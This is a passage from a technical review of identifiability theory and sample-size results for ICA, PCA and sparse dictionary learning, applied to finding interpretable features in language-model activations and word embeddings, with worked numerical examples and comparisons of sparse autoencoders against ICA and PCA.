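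If all moments are finite, a short argument proves this. As before, the m-th cumulant tensor of x is a weighted sum over the columns:

κₘ(x) = κₘ(s₁) a₁^⊗m + … + κₘ(sₙ) aₙ^⊗m

Here a^⊗m is the array of all products of m entries of a. For m = 2 it is the matrix aaᵀ.

Suppose another matrix, with columns b₁, b₂ and so on, also fits the data, but none of its columns lies along the same line as a₁. Both descriptions must produce the same tensor for every m. For each of the other lines in either description, choose a vector that is perpendicular to that line but not to a₁. Multiply the difference between the two tensors by these vectors, one for each subscript, using a₁ for any subscripts left over, and sum over the subscripts. Every term vanishes except the one for a₁, so κₘ(s₁) must be zero. This works for every m above a certain size, so all the cumulants of s₁ beyond that order vanish. By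 Marcinkiewicz's theorem, s₁ is then Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.

For two descriptions with n features each, the argument uses cumulants of order 2n − 1 or higher. With 16,384 features, that means cumulants of order at least 32,767, which no one could estimate. Typical arrangements need much lower orders.

The theorem doesn't separate features whose directions are exact opposites. If a₂ = −a₁, the two features contribute a₁(s₁ − s₂), and we can treat s₁ − s₂ as a single source. Independence lets us identify the line, but not tell that two features share it. This may matter in practice, because Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models used such opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity levels. Knowing that feature strengths are never negative helps, because if the two features are rarely active together, a positive value along a₁ usually comes from the first feature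 and a negative value from the second.

### How many features the fourth cumulants can identify

For most choices of directions, a single low-order cumulant tensor is enough. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, prove that a typical tensor of order m ≥ 3 in d dimensions splits into r terms of the form a^⊗m in only one way, as long as

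r < C(d + m − 1, m) / d

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The right side is the number of distinct entries divided by the number of unknowns in each term. There are only three exceptions, all in six dimensions or fewer, and each has exactly two decompositions.

In 768 dimensions, the limit is 98,688 terms at order three and about 19 million at order four. Both limits are well above 16,384 features, so for typical directions either the skewness or the kurtosis of the features would identify them all, provided it isn't zero for any feature. In two dimensions, the limit at order four is 2.5, so the theorem doesn't cover three features. The five distinct fourth cumulants are too few to determine three directions and three weights.

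"Typical" here means all choices of directions except a set of probability zero. Directions that a network has learned may not be typical, because training can favour symmetric arrangements. For example, a 768-dimensional space has room for 384 triangles in mutually perpendicular planes. These hold 1,152 features, far fewer than 19 million, but if the three features in each triangle were identically distributed, we could rotate every triangle within its plane without changing any fourth cumulant. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy models often form small regular groups in perpendicular subspaces, including triangles. They expect superposition in real networks to be less uniform, because real features differ in importance and sparsity and are often correlated.

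### If one source is Gaussian

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* gives an exact condition that also allows for one Gaussian source. Assume that no two columns lie along the same line. Then A is identifiable for every choice of independent sources with at most one Gaussian among them if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices

a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ, …, aₙaₙᵀ

equals bbᵀ for a vector b that lies along none of the columns. The weights may be negative.

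The theorem's condition involves only these second powers because it is needed only for the Gaussian source. The non-Gaussian columns are identifiable without this condition. A Gaussian source has no higher cumulants, so the only information about its direction is in the covariance, and the condition rules out other directions that would fit the same covariance.

The triangle fails this test. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has three distinct entries, so the second powers of any three columns in different directions span all such matrices, including bbᵀ for every b. The three on/off features may still be identifiable, because the condition covers every permitted choice of sources, including those with a Gaussian among them, and the on/off features are all non-Gaussian.

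The paper gives an example with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let s₁ and s₂ be exponential variables and let r₁ and r₂ be Gaussians with variance 1, all independent. Two descriptions produce exactly the same data:

| Columns | Sources |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | s₁, s₂ − r₁ + r₂, r₁ + r₂ |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) | s₁ + r₁, s₂, r₂ |

In both cases x = (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂), and the three sources are independent. The sum and difference of r₁ and r₂ are independent because both are Gaussian with the same variance. Both descriptions have the same two non-Gaussian directions, but the Gaussian source lies along (1, 1) in one and (1, 2) in the other. The example works by moving Gaussian noise from one source to another.

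The condition is much easier to meet in higher dimensions. Typical matrices satisfy it if they have at most d(d − 1)/2 columns, which is 294,528 for d = 768. Matrices with more than d(d − 1)/2 + 1 columns never satisfy it. A single Gaussian source among 16,384 features would therefore cause no difficulty in principle, but two would still mix with each other.

Even when we can identify A, the distributions of the sources may remain ambiguous. Take four directions in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Equal amounts of independent Gaussian noise along the first and third directions produce the same round cloud as equal amounts along the second and fourth. If one of these pairs of sources contains such noise, we can move it to the other pair, which changes the variances of the sources but not their directions or the distribution of the data.

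### Finding the directions

Searching for the directions of greatest kurtosis can work for a square A, but it isn't reliable for an overcomplete one. Suppose two features have the same positive fourth cumulant and directions 30 degrees apart, and there are no other features. The fourth cumulant of the data is 1.56 times that of one feature along either direction and 1.74 times halfway between them, so the search would find the halfway direction instead of either feature. With a square A, whitening would first make the two directions perpendicular. Whitening can't make all the columns of an overcomplete A perpendicular, because there are more columns than dimensions, so algorithms have to decompose the whole tensor instead.

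*Subspace Power Method for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition and Generalized PCA* (Kileel and Pereira, 2019) rearranges the tensor into a matrix, uses it to build a modified tensor, and then finds the terms one at a time by repeated multiplication. The paper proves guarantees when the number of terms is at most roughly the square root of the number of tensor entries. At order four in 768 dimensions, that is hundreds of thousands of terms, which is far fewer than the 19 million for which the decomposition can be unique but still more than 16,384. In simulations the method was about ten times faster than earlier algorithms. In 768 dimensions, though, storing the distinct fourth cumulants would take 58 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the estimates would also contain error.

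*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) avoids fourth cumulants. It uses the second derivatives of the function log E[exp(tᵀx)] at several points t. Because the sources are independent, the matrix of second derivatives at t is

K₁″(a₁ᵀt) a₁a₁ᵀ + … + Kₙ″(aₙᵀt) aₙaₙᵀ

where Kᵢ is the same function for source i alone. This matrix is the covariance of the data when each sample counts in proportion to exp(tᵀx). For a Gaussian source, Kᵢ″ is constant and reweighting has no effect. For non-Gaussian sources, changing t changes the weights on the second powers, much as a change of condition did in the method based on two covariance matrices.

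In the triangle with p = 0.1, the ordinary covariance has a variance of 0.135 in every direction. Reweighting with t = a₁ changes the variance to 0.208 along a₁ and 0.089 perpendicular to it. With t = −a₃, the variance is 0.103 along t and 0.196 perpendicular to it. The reweighted covariance distinguishes a feature from its opposite, which neither the ordinary covariance nor the fourth cumulants can do.

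The algorithm uses enough of these matrices to estimate the space that the second powers span. It then uses semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, to find the matrices of the form aaᵀ in that space. This step can succeed only if every such matrix in the space comes from a feature, which is the same condition as for a Gaussian source. The algorithm therefore can't recover the triangle, even though its features are identifiable. The condition does hold for 16,384 typical directions in 768 dimensions.

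### Identification from sparsity alone

Theorems about sparse dictionary learning replace independence with the assumption that each data vector combines at most k of the n columns, in which case we call its coefficients k-sparse. Two different k-sparse vectors must not produce the same data, or no method could tell them apart:

As = As′ only if s = s′, for all k-sparse s and s′

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this the spark condition. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Because the difference between two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k non-zero entries, the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, which means the spark is greater than 2k.

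Almost every matrix with at least 2k rows meets this condition, so 768 dimensions allow up to 384 active features at a time. The triangle has a spark of 3, because any two of its columns are linearly independent but all three are not, so it meets the condition only for k = 1. When two features are active, the input can be ambiguous. For example, a₁ + a₂ equals −a₃, so it could come from the first two features or from the third alone with a negative coefficient. If the three features are statistically independent and each is active with probability p = 0.1, two or more are active on 2.8% of inputs. Those inputs violate the assumption that at most one feature is active, although statistical independence still identifies the directions.

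Hillar and Sommer prove that, under the spark condition, a suitable set of

N = k C(n, k)²

data vectors is enough to determine the dictionary. Any other dictionary with n columns that reproduces these data exactly, using k-sparse coefficients, must equal A up to order, sign and scale, and its coefficients must match as well. For 20 features with two active at a time, there are 190 possible pairs and N is 2 × 190² = 72,200.

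The proof is easiest to follow for k = 2, where each data vector lies in one of 190 planes, each spanned by a pair of features. A rival dictionary with 20 columns also has only 190 planes. If each original plane contains 380 vectors, no two along the same line, then at least two vectors from each original plane must lie in the same rival plane. Two vectors along different lines determine a plane, so the two planes are the same. Every plane of the original dictionary therefore appears in the rival. All the planes that involve the French feature intersect along the French direction, and Hillar and Sommer use a combinatorial argument to show that the rival must contain that direction too.

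The theorem covers any algorithm that reconstructs such data exactly with k-sparse coefficients. Sparse autoencoders estimate this kind of dictionary, but their reconstructions are approximate. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to noisy data and shows that the error in the recovered columns is at most proportional to the noise, if the noise is small enough. The extended theorem also needs fewer samples, because not every combination of features has to appear. With the 20 features arranged in a circle, the 20 neighbouring pairs are enough.

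| Result for n = 20, k = 2 | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of coefficients that works for every A | 72,200 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, allowing for noise | 3,820 |
| Hillar and Sommer, three random draws from each pair for a given A | 570 |

These counts are sufficient but not necessary, and they grow extremely fast. For 16,384 features with 50 active at a time, the first formula gives about 10²⁹⁴. The theorem therefore shows that identification is possible, but it does not give a realistic estimate of the data required.

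Some data sets have more than one solution. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, construct nine points in three dimensions that two different dictionaries fit equally well. Three of the points lie on each plane spanned by a pair of features, and adding one more point to any of these planes makes the solution unique. They also prove that when there are no more features than dimensions, the number of samples sufficient for a unique solution grows only in proportion to n, as long as a fixed share of the coefficients is zero and the points are well spread among the subspaces. They leave the overcomplete case for future work.

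The sparsity theorems allow correlated features, such as French and Paris, as long as the data include enough other combinations. But sparsity must mean that few features are active on each input. The theorems don't apply to the earlier example of sparse data with no preferred directions, because its coordinates are all active together, so the data are not k-sparse for any k below n.

Hillar and Sommer tested the theory on 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs. They used a random matrix to compress each patch to half as many numbers, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed data. The dictionary's columns looked like noise, but correlating the learned coefficients with the original patches revealed the familiar edge patterns. Without access to the compression matrix, sparse coding had recovered much the same features as it does from uncompressed images. This is encouraging evidence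 that the method is robust, because real photographs only approximately meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Recovering the coefficients

Even when A is known, we still have to find which features are active on a particular input. The spark condition guarantees that only one k-sparse answer exists, but finding it could require trying every combination of k columns. Two stronger conditions, low coherence and the restricted isometry property, guarantee that a practical search will find it.

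The coherence μ of a dictionary with columns of length one is the largest absolute value of aᵢᵀaⱼ over all pairs of different columns. It is 0 when all the columns are perpendicular and 1 when two lie along the same line. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then the spark is greater than 2k, so the k-sparse answer is unique. To see why, consider the matrix of inner products between any 2k columns. It has ones on the diagonal, and the other entries in each row add up to at most (2k − 1)μ in absolute value, which is less than 1. Such a matrix is always invertible, so the columns are linearly independent.

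The same bound guarantees that we can find the answer by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, subject to reproducing x exactly. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For the triangle, μ is 0.5, so the bound allows one active feature, which is the same limit that its spark gives.

Coherence gives a pessimistic guarantee, because it depends on the worst pair of columns. For 16,384 columns in 768 dimensions, μ can't be less than

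√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))) ≈ 0.035

so even the best possible dictionary has a guarantee for at most 14 active features. With random directions, the closest pair typically has an inner product of about 0.2, and the guarantee covers only two.

The restricted isometry property considers groups of columns rather than pairs. A dictionary has this property at level k, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

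for every k-sparse s. Any k columns then behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If the property holds at level 2k with δ < 1, no two k-sparse vectors can produce the same data, which is the spark condition. If δ is below about 0.41, the convex search recovers every k-sparse vector exactly, and noise in x causes an error at most proportional to the noise.

Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when

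d ≥ C k log(n/k)

for some constant C, which here is a number and not a count of combinations. With 16,384 features and 50 active, k log(n/k) is about 290, so 768 dimensions are enough if C is no more than about 2.6. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of active features and only logarithmically with the total.

A learned dictionary isn't random, so it may not have these properties. Computing its coherence only requires comparing every pair of columns. But Garfinkle and Hillar note that deciding whether a matrix satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this efficiently for every large dictionary.

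## How much data is needed, and how rare can a feature be?

Identifiability results assume unlimited data. In practice, the number of activation vectors needed to find a feature's direction depends heavily on the algorithm. For one simple problem in 768 dimensions, it ranges from about a thousand to hundreds of billions. Rare features add a separate difficulty, because even a large sample may contain only a handful of their activations.

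### One direction hidden in Gaussian noise

Ricci and colleagues study data that are Gaussian in every direction but one. Each data vector has the form

x = S(√β ν v + z)

where v is an unknown unit vector, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction, and β sets the strength of the signal. Before the multiplication by S, the variance along v is 1 + β, so PCA would find v easily. The matrix S whitens the data by shrinking them along v by a factor of √(1 + β), which leaves PCA with no information about v.

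The only remaining trace of v is the shape of the distribution along it, which has an excess kurtosis of −2β²/(1 + β)². For β = 15, the value in their experiments, this is about −1.76. Let α = wᵀv be the overlap between v and a unit vector w, that is, the cosine of the angle between them. For any contrast function G, the average that ICA optimises is a power series in α:

E[G(wᵀx)] = C₀ + C₁α + C₂α² + C₃α³ + C₄α⁴ + …

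C₁ is zero because the data have mean zero, C₂ is zero because whitening makes the variance the same in every direction, and C₃ is zero because ν is symmetric. The first term that depends on v is therefore of order four. If the contrast is kurtosis, this is the only term that depends on v, since the excess kurtosis along w is α⁴ times its value along v.

A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap α of about 1/√d with v. For d = 768, α is about 0.036 and α⁴, which is about 1/d², is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The function is therefore almost flat at a random starting point, so an algorithm uses most of its data to determine which way to move.

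### The price of each algorithm

The table shows how the number of samples N has to grow with d, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the result for d = 768.

| Method | Samples | d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 768 |
| Best known efficient algorithms for noisy data | d² | 590,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, suitably smoothed loss | d² | 590,000 |
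| Stochastic gradient descent, ordinary loss | d³ | 453 million |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 350 billion |

FastICA needs many samples because its first step must detect a small signal in much larger noise. With kurtosis as the contrast, the expected update points along v and has length kα³, or about k/d^(3/2), where k is the size of the excess kurtosis along v. Averaging over N samples leaves an error of about 1/√N in each of the d coordinates, so the error vector has length about √(d/N). The signal is longer than the error vector only if N exceeds about d⁴.

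Ricci and colleagues prove that on the order of d⁴ samples are enough for a single FastICA step to recover v almost exactly when d is large. With d³ or fewer, the overlap after one step is no better than that of a random direction, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers only the first step, but they also simulated several steps in 50 dimensions. With 2,500 samples per step (d²), FastICA made no progress. With about 270,000 it improved slowly and erratically, and with 6.25 million (d⁴) it found v within a few steps. Reusing the same samples at every step gave similar results.

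Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, takes many small steps, and here each step uses one new sample. It succeeds with slightly more than d³ samples and fails with fewer. Smoothing can reduce this to d². The smoothed loss at w is the average loss over directions of the form w + λz, rescaled to length one, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The best choice of λ is d^(1/4), which is 5.3 for d = 768, so the directions are about 79 degrees from w. Averaging over them collects information from regions where the loss is less flat.

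Smoothing helps only if the contrast function's expansion also begins at order four. The standard contrasts, log cosh z and −exp(−z²/2), have a second-order part that adds only noise on whitened data, so smoothed gradient descent still needs d³ samples with them. The polynomial z⁴ − 6z² + 3 has no such part, and its average on whitened data is the excess kurtosis. Ricci and colleagues point out that choosing the right contrast generally requires knowing the data distribution.

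A simpler method also works with on the order of d² samples. Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, analyse a version of the earlier covariance matrix that weights each sample by its squared length. Here only one direction has non-zero excess kurtosis, so v is the eigenvector whose eigenvalue differs from the rest. Subtracting about d from each squared length leaves weights that vary by only about √(2d). The sampling error in the matrix is then of order d/√N, so this eigenvalue can be distinguished from the others once N is well above (d/k)².

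### Why too few samples mislead a search for kurtosis

A real layer would have many non-Gaussian directions. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) treats the case where all d sources are independent and have non-zero excess kurtosis. It proves that the smallest achievable error with N samples, measured as the sine of the angle to the true direction, is on the order of √(d/N). An error of 0.1, about six degrees, takes on the order of 100d samples, or 77,000 for d = 768.

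They also prove that maximising the sample's kurtosis can't achieve this. Below order d² samples, the direction of greatest sample kurtosis is almost perpendicular to every true source direction. This can happen because a direction that points straight at one data vector can have higher sample kurtosis than a source direction. A whitened vector has length about √d, so that one sample contributes about d²/N to the average fourth power. With N = 100,000 samples in d = 768 dimensions, that is 5.9, about twice the excess kurtosis of a Laplace source.

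Särelä and Vigário (2003) warn in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that ICA algorithms return spurious, spike-like sources when there are too few samples or too much noise. They demonstrate this on artificial signals and on recordings of the brain's magnetic field.

Auddy and Yuan fix the estimate by limiting the influence of large values when they average the fourth powers. This achieves the optimal error with order d samples, but it requires a separate estimate for each of up to 9^d directions, which is about 10^733 for d = 768. Their practical method needs order d² samples. It takes a randomly weighted sum of slices of the estimated fourth cumulant tensor and starts FastICA from the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. The random weights separate the eigenvalues even when all the kurtoses are equal. From this starting point, FastICA reaches the optimal error. With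 random starting points, the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with d.

Auddy and Yuan prove that algorithms whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the data need at least d² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and Mao and Wein prove a similar bound for one sparse direction. These results cover many practical methods but not all fast ones. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) and *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) independently present a fast algorithm that needs only d + 1 samples, or 769 in 768 dimensions, when the hidden coordinate takes evenly spaced values with almost no noise. The algorithm fails with any appreciable noise, so it is unlikely to help with activations.

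*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds for a broader class of tests, those that compare a low-degree polynomial with any threshold. If the hidden distribution matches the first m moments of a Gaussian, with m even, such tests need roughly d^(m/4) samples. The narrower classes studied earlier need about d^(m/2), and the paper gives examples where a threshold test succeeds with fewer. A symmetric source with non-zero kurtosis matches the Gaussian only up to the third moment, so the largest even m is 2 and the new bound is √d. This is less than the d samples that any method needs, so it doesn't settle whether d² is necessary.

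Sources with zero excess kurtosis require more samples. One example is a variable that is +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each and otherwise zero. The sixth moment is the lowest that distinguishes it from a Gaussian of the same variance. Mao and Wein report that a sixth-order version of their method needs more than about d³ samples, which is 453 million for d = 768.

### Weak and strong kurtosis

These thresholds treat kurtosis as a fixed number, but the amount of data also depends on how far it is from zero. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, study varimax on d independent factors that share the same excess kurtosis k > 0. They assume no noise and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Varimax then recovers the rotation if N is at least a constant times the larger of

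d log N / k²  and  d² (log N)² / k

For 768 factors, the second expression is larger unless the excess kurtosis k is below roughly 0.0001, so halving k about doubles the sufficient sample size. When k is closer to zero, the Gaussian value, the first expression is larger, and halving k quadruples the sufficient sample size. Han and Zhang don't know whether this much data is necessary when k is small. For a fixed k, they prove that varimax fails with fewer than about d² samples by constructing a rotation whose axes follow individual data points and which scores higher than the true rotation.

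Strong kurtosis reduces the number of samples needed. In the rough argument for FastICA, the signal is proportional to the excess kurtosis k, so the sample size should scale as d⁴/k². For a feature that is active on 1% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of 297, the 350 billion samples would fall to about 4 million.

Mao and Wein prove a result of this kind for their own method. Their hidden source is zero except with probability p, when it takes a Gaussian value. Recovery succeeds if N is much larger than each of

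d,  (dp)²,  1/p

The second quantity falls as the source becomes sparser, and it is smaller than d once p is below 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. Such sparse sources are therefore easier to find than dense ones, as long as the sample contains enough activations. Below that frequency, one can even tell which samples are active from the length of the data vector. For example, the squared length of a Gaussian vector in 768 dimensions is 768, give or take 39, and an activation of a source with p = 0.001 and variance 1 adds about 1,000.

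FastICA needs less data on photographs than the d⁴ theorem suggests. Ricci and colleagues ran it on ImageNet patches of increasing size. The loss stayed close to its starting value with 2d patches but fell from the first steps with 2d².

They tested two possible explanations for the faster recovery. Photographs have non-zero third cumulants, but FastICA's usual contrasts are symmetric and can't detect them. When the hidden variable was skewed and had zero excess kurtosis, the algorithm found nothing. Photographs also have heavy tails, but replacing ν with a Laplace variable gave the same scaling with d as random signs, though with larger fluctuations. They also compared the average fourth power along edge filters with that along random directions. The ratio is 2 for a hidden Laplace variable and was larger for photographs. Strong kurtosis is therefore a plausible reason for the faster recovery,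 but the ratio for photographs had not converged even for the largest patches.

Applying any of these numbers to language models is an extrapolation. The theorems assume independent samples from an artificial distribution with either one non-Gaussian direction or exactly d independent sources. Finding features in activations might be easier, because many features are very sparse and a random start is closer to the nearest of many directions than to a single one. It might also be harder, because the features are dependent and probably outnumber the dimensions, and neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent. The powers of d are a guide to which algorithms will struggle, but 590,000 is not a reliable estimate of how many tokens a 768-dimensional layer requires.

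### Rare features against a background

Suppose a feature is active with probability p and has size a when active. It adds p(1 − p)a² to the variance along its direction, which is close to pa² when p is small. A feature with p = 0.00001 would need a size of 158 to match the variance of a feature of size 1 that is active half the time. PCA therefore ranks rare features low, so discarding low-variance directions before running FastICA can remove them.

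A feature's own excess kurtosis grows as 1/p, but a projection onto its direction also picks up other features and noise, which dilute the excess kurtosis that ICA relies on. *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the correction for a Gaussian background. If the feature's variance is r times that of the background, the excess kurtosis shrinks by a factor of (r/(1 + r))². For a rare feature, r is small and this factor falls as p², so the projection's excess kurtosis falls as the feature gets rarer, making the feature harder for ICA to find.

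The table applies the formula to an on/off feature of size 10 in a background of variance 1.

| p | Activations per million tokens | Variance added | Excess kurtosis, feature alone | With background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 9 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 95 | 23.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 995 | 8.2 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 9,995 | 0.98 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 | 99,995 | 0.1 |

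The observable kurtosis peaks near p = 0.01, where the feature and the background have about equal variance. Below that, it falls in proportion to p.

Even so, kurtosis is more sensitive than variance to the rarest feature in the table. With a million Gaussian samples, the standard error is 0.0014 for variance and 0.005 for excess kurtosis. The feature adds 0.001 to the variance, which is less than one standard error, but its excess kurtosis of 0.1 is 20 standard errors from zero. This test works only if the feature's direction is already known. In a search over all 768 dimensions, the direction of any single data vector has an excess kurtosis of about d²/N, or 0.59, which is six times the feature's. The feature's excess kurtosis would exceed that of these spurious directions only above about 6 million samples.

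Some limits don't depend on the method. Even if we knew exactly which ten tokens in a million activate the feature and averaged their activation vectors, the estimated direction would be about 41 degrees off, because the average would contain the feature's direction with length 10 plus background noise of length √(768/10), or about 8.8. Reducing the error to 10 degrees takes about 250 activations, which at p = 0.00001 means 25 million tokens. With 8 billion activation vectors, the number Bricken and colleagues used, a feature of the same strength could be as rare as 3 in 100 million and still be estimated to within about 10 degrees.

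### The noise in a fourth moment

The sampling error of a fourth moment depends on the eighth moment, which is very large for rare features. For an on/off feature in a direction with no other activity, the estimated fourth moment is proportional to the number of activations in the sample. If we expect ten activations, the standard deviation of the count is about 3.2, so the estimate has a standard error of about 32%.

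When the strengths vary, the error is much larger. If they follow an exponential distribution, the relative error is √(70/m) with m activations, or 265% when m is ten. Reducing it to 10% takes 7,000 activations, which at p = 0.00001 means 700 million tokens. Estimating the second moment to the same accuracy takes only 600 activations. In a typical set of ten exponential strengths, the largest accounts for nearly four-fifths of the sum of fourth powers, so the estimate depends mostly on one token.

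A single outlier can outweigh the feature. Ten activations of size 10 add 100,000 to the sum of fourth powers, while one artefact of size 20 adds 160,000.

With the bounded contrast −exp(−z²/2), the artefact shifts the average by only about 0.4 times as much as the real feature does. But this contrast is also less sensitive than kurtosis, because it gives little weight to the few extreme values that provide most of the evidence for a rare feature. Along the feature's direction, the bounded average differs from its Gaussian value by about 1.4 standard errors, compared with 20 for kurtosis.

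Sparse reconstruction lies between the two. Suppose a dictionary gains a column of length one along the feature's direction, and training minimises the SAE loss with penalty weight λ. Ignoring the background, the best coefficient on an active token is a − λ/2, and the loss on that token falls by

(a − λ/2)²

Large activations count roughly as their square, so the artefact of size 20 counts as much as about four or five ordinary activations, compared with sixteen under kurtosis. However, the saving averaged over all tokens is p(a − λ/2)², so representing a feature with p = 0.00001 reduces the loss by a thousandth as much as representing an equally strong one with p = 0.01. If a dictionary has too few columns for all the features, the loss falls most when it represents the common ones, and in synthetic tests SAEs tend to miss the rarest features.

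Adding columns helps only if the sample contains enough activations of the feature. With λ = 6, a column for the size-10 feature reduces the training loss by 49 on each active token, or 490 over ten activations. A column that points along one ordinary data vector, of length about 27.7, reduces the loss by (27.7 − 3)², or 610, on that vector alone. With ten activations, memorising a single token therefore lowers the loss more than learning the feature does. With a hundred, learning the feature is clearly better, because its column lowers the loss by 4,900. In a real layer the margin would differ, because other columns would already account for much of each vector and leave less to memorise.

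## What do PCA and ICA find in language-model activations?

Language-model activations violate most of the assumptions behind the sample-size results, so how well PCA and ICA work on them has to be tested experimentally. Because nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers check whether people or other models can explain what activates a direction, and whether the direction helps to classify or edit activations. ICA does clearly better than PCA on these measures. Most of the ICA components that researchers have examined respond to something recognisable, often a single word or a short phrase. It is much less certain that these components are the features the network uses.

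### The first comparison

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAE features with principal components, ICA components, random directions and the individual coordinates of the activation vector. They scored directions from Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and worked mostly on its 512-dimensional residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

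To score a direction, the researchers collected the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly and showed five of them to GPT-4, which wrote a short description of the pattern. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation on every token of ten new fragments, five that activated the direction strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For example, a feature GPT-4 described as legal terms and court case references scored 0.19, and one described mainly as the number 5 scored 0.57.

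In the early layers, SAE features had a far higher average score than the alternatives, across 150 directions per method. ICA was the best of the other methods and matched the SAE in layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE had almost no advantage over the alternatives.

Two further tests narrow down the source of the SAE's advantage. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens because the network subtracts a threshold, whereas a PCA or ICA component always has some value. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ran versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the strongest few components on each token, which closed only a small part of the gap. They also trained SAEs with fewer features than dimensions, and these features were about as interpretable as those of larger SAEs. So the advantage in this test did not depend on finding more directions than dimensions, which standard ICA can't do.

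PCA did worse. In a preliminary round of the project, on a layer of 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the rest were no easier to interpret than single neurons. This may be partly because later components usually have similar variances, which makes their directions nearly arbitrary.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA on an editing task. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers changed the activations along a few chosen directions to try to make the model respond as if the sentence had named a different person. SAE features achieved the same change in output with fewer and smaller edits than principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, which suggests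 that it came from sparsity rather than training alone. The researchers did not include ICA in this test.

### Does kurtosis predict interpretability?

If features are sparse, directions with high kurtosis should be easier to explain. Cunningham and colleagues checked this across the features of their SAEs and found a weak link. The correlation between a feature's kurtosis and its interpretability score is 0.24 in their text but 0.15 in their table, so kurtosis accounts for about 2% to 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation with the score was about 0.2 for skewness and 0.02 for variance, which PCA maximises.

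They use the central limit theorem to explain the link. The interference that a direction picks up from many other features should be roughly Gaussian, so a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails. They suggest that this is also why ICA was the best of the alternatives.

The correlation may be low partly because every direction in this sample came from an SAE. Sparse training had already removed most directions with low kurtosis, and a correlation is usually weaker when one variable covers a narrow range. A fairer test would include directions with kurtosis near zero, as the later work on ICA does.

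### Word embeddings

Researchers had already applied ICA to word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) found that most components corresponded to semantic features. They tested this by adding an unrelated word to a component's top words and asking people and language models to pick it out.

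Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared several methods on 300-dimensional embeddings. Car words score highest on one of their ICA axes and Italian words on another, and "ferrari" scores highly on both. In their version of the intruder test, the score is the intruder's distance from the top words divided by the typical distance among the top words. A score of 1 would mean that the intruder fits in as well as the rest. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and PCA 1.13.

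They also tested identifiability by running ICA separately on sets of embeddings, each trained on text in a different language. When they matched the axes between languages, many lined up, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, and plants. The principal components matched much less well. If ICA were returning an arbitrary rotation, we would not expect its axes to match between separately trained embeddings.

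Yamagiwa and colleagues then used the matched axes to translate words from English into five languages. They repeated the test after applying a different random linear transformation to each set of embeddings. The table gives the percentage of words for which the top answer was correct.

| Method | Original embeddings | After random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, trained on translation pairs | 84.7 | 55.3 |
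| Best rotation, trained on translation pairs | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA translates poorly, but the random transformations hardly affect its results. The theory predicts this robustness because whitening removes the effect of any invertible linear map except for a rotation, which ICA then finds.

The independence assumption still fails. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measured the dependence that remained between ICA components and found that the most dependent pairs were close in meaning and shared many words. Related topics still tended to occur together, even though ICA had made the components as independent as a linear map could. Comon's theorem needs independence to guarantee that the axes are the sources, so without it, the evidence that ICA has found something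 real has to come from tests like the match between languages.

### Why raw activations defeat FastICA

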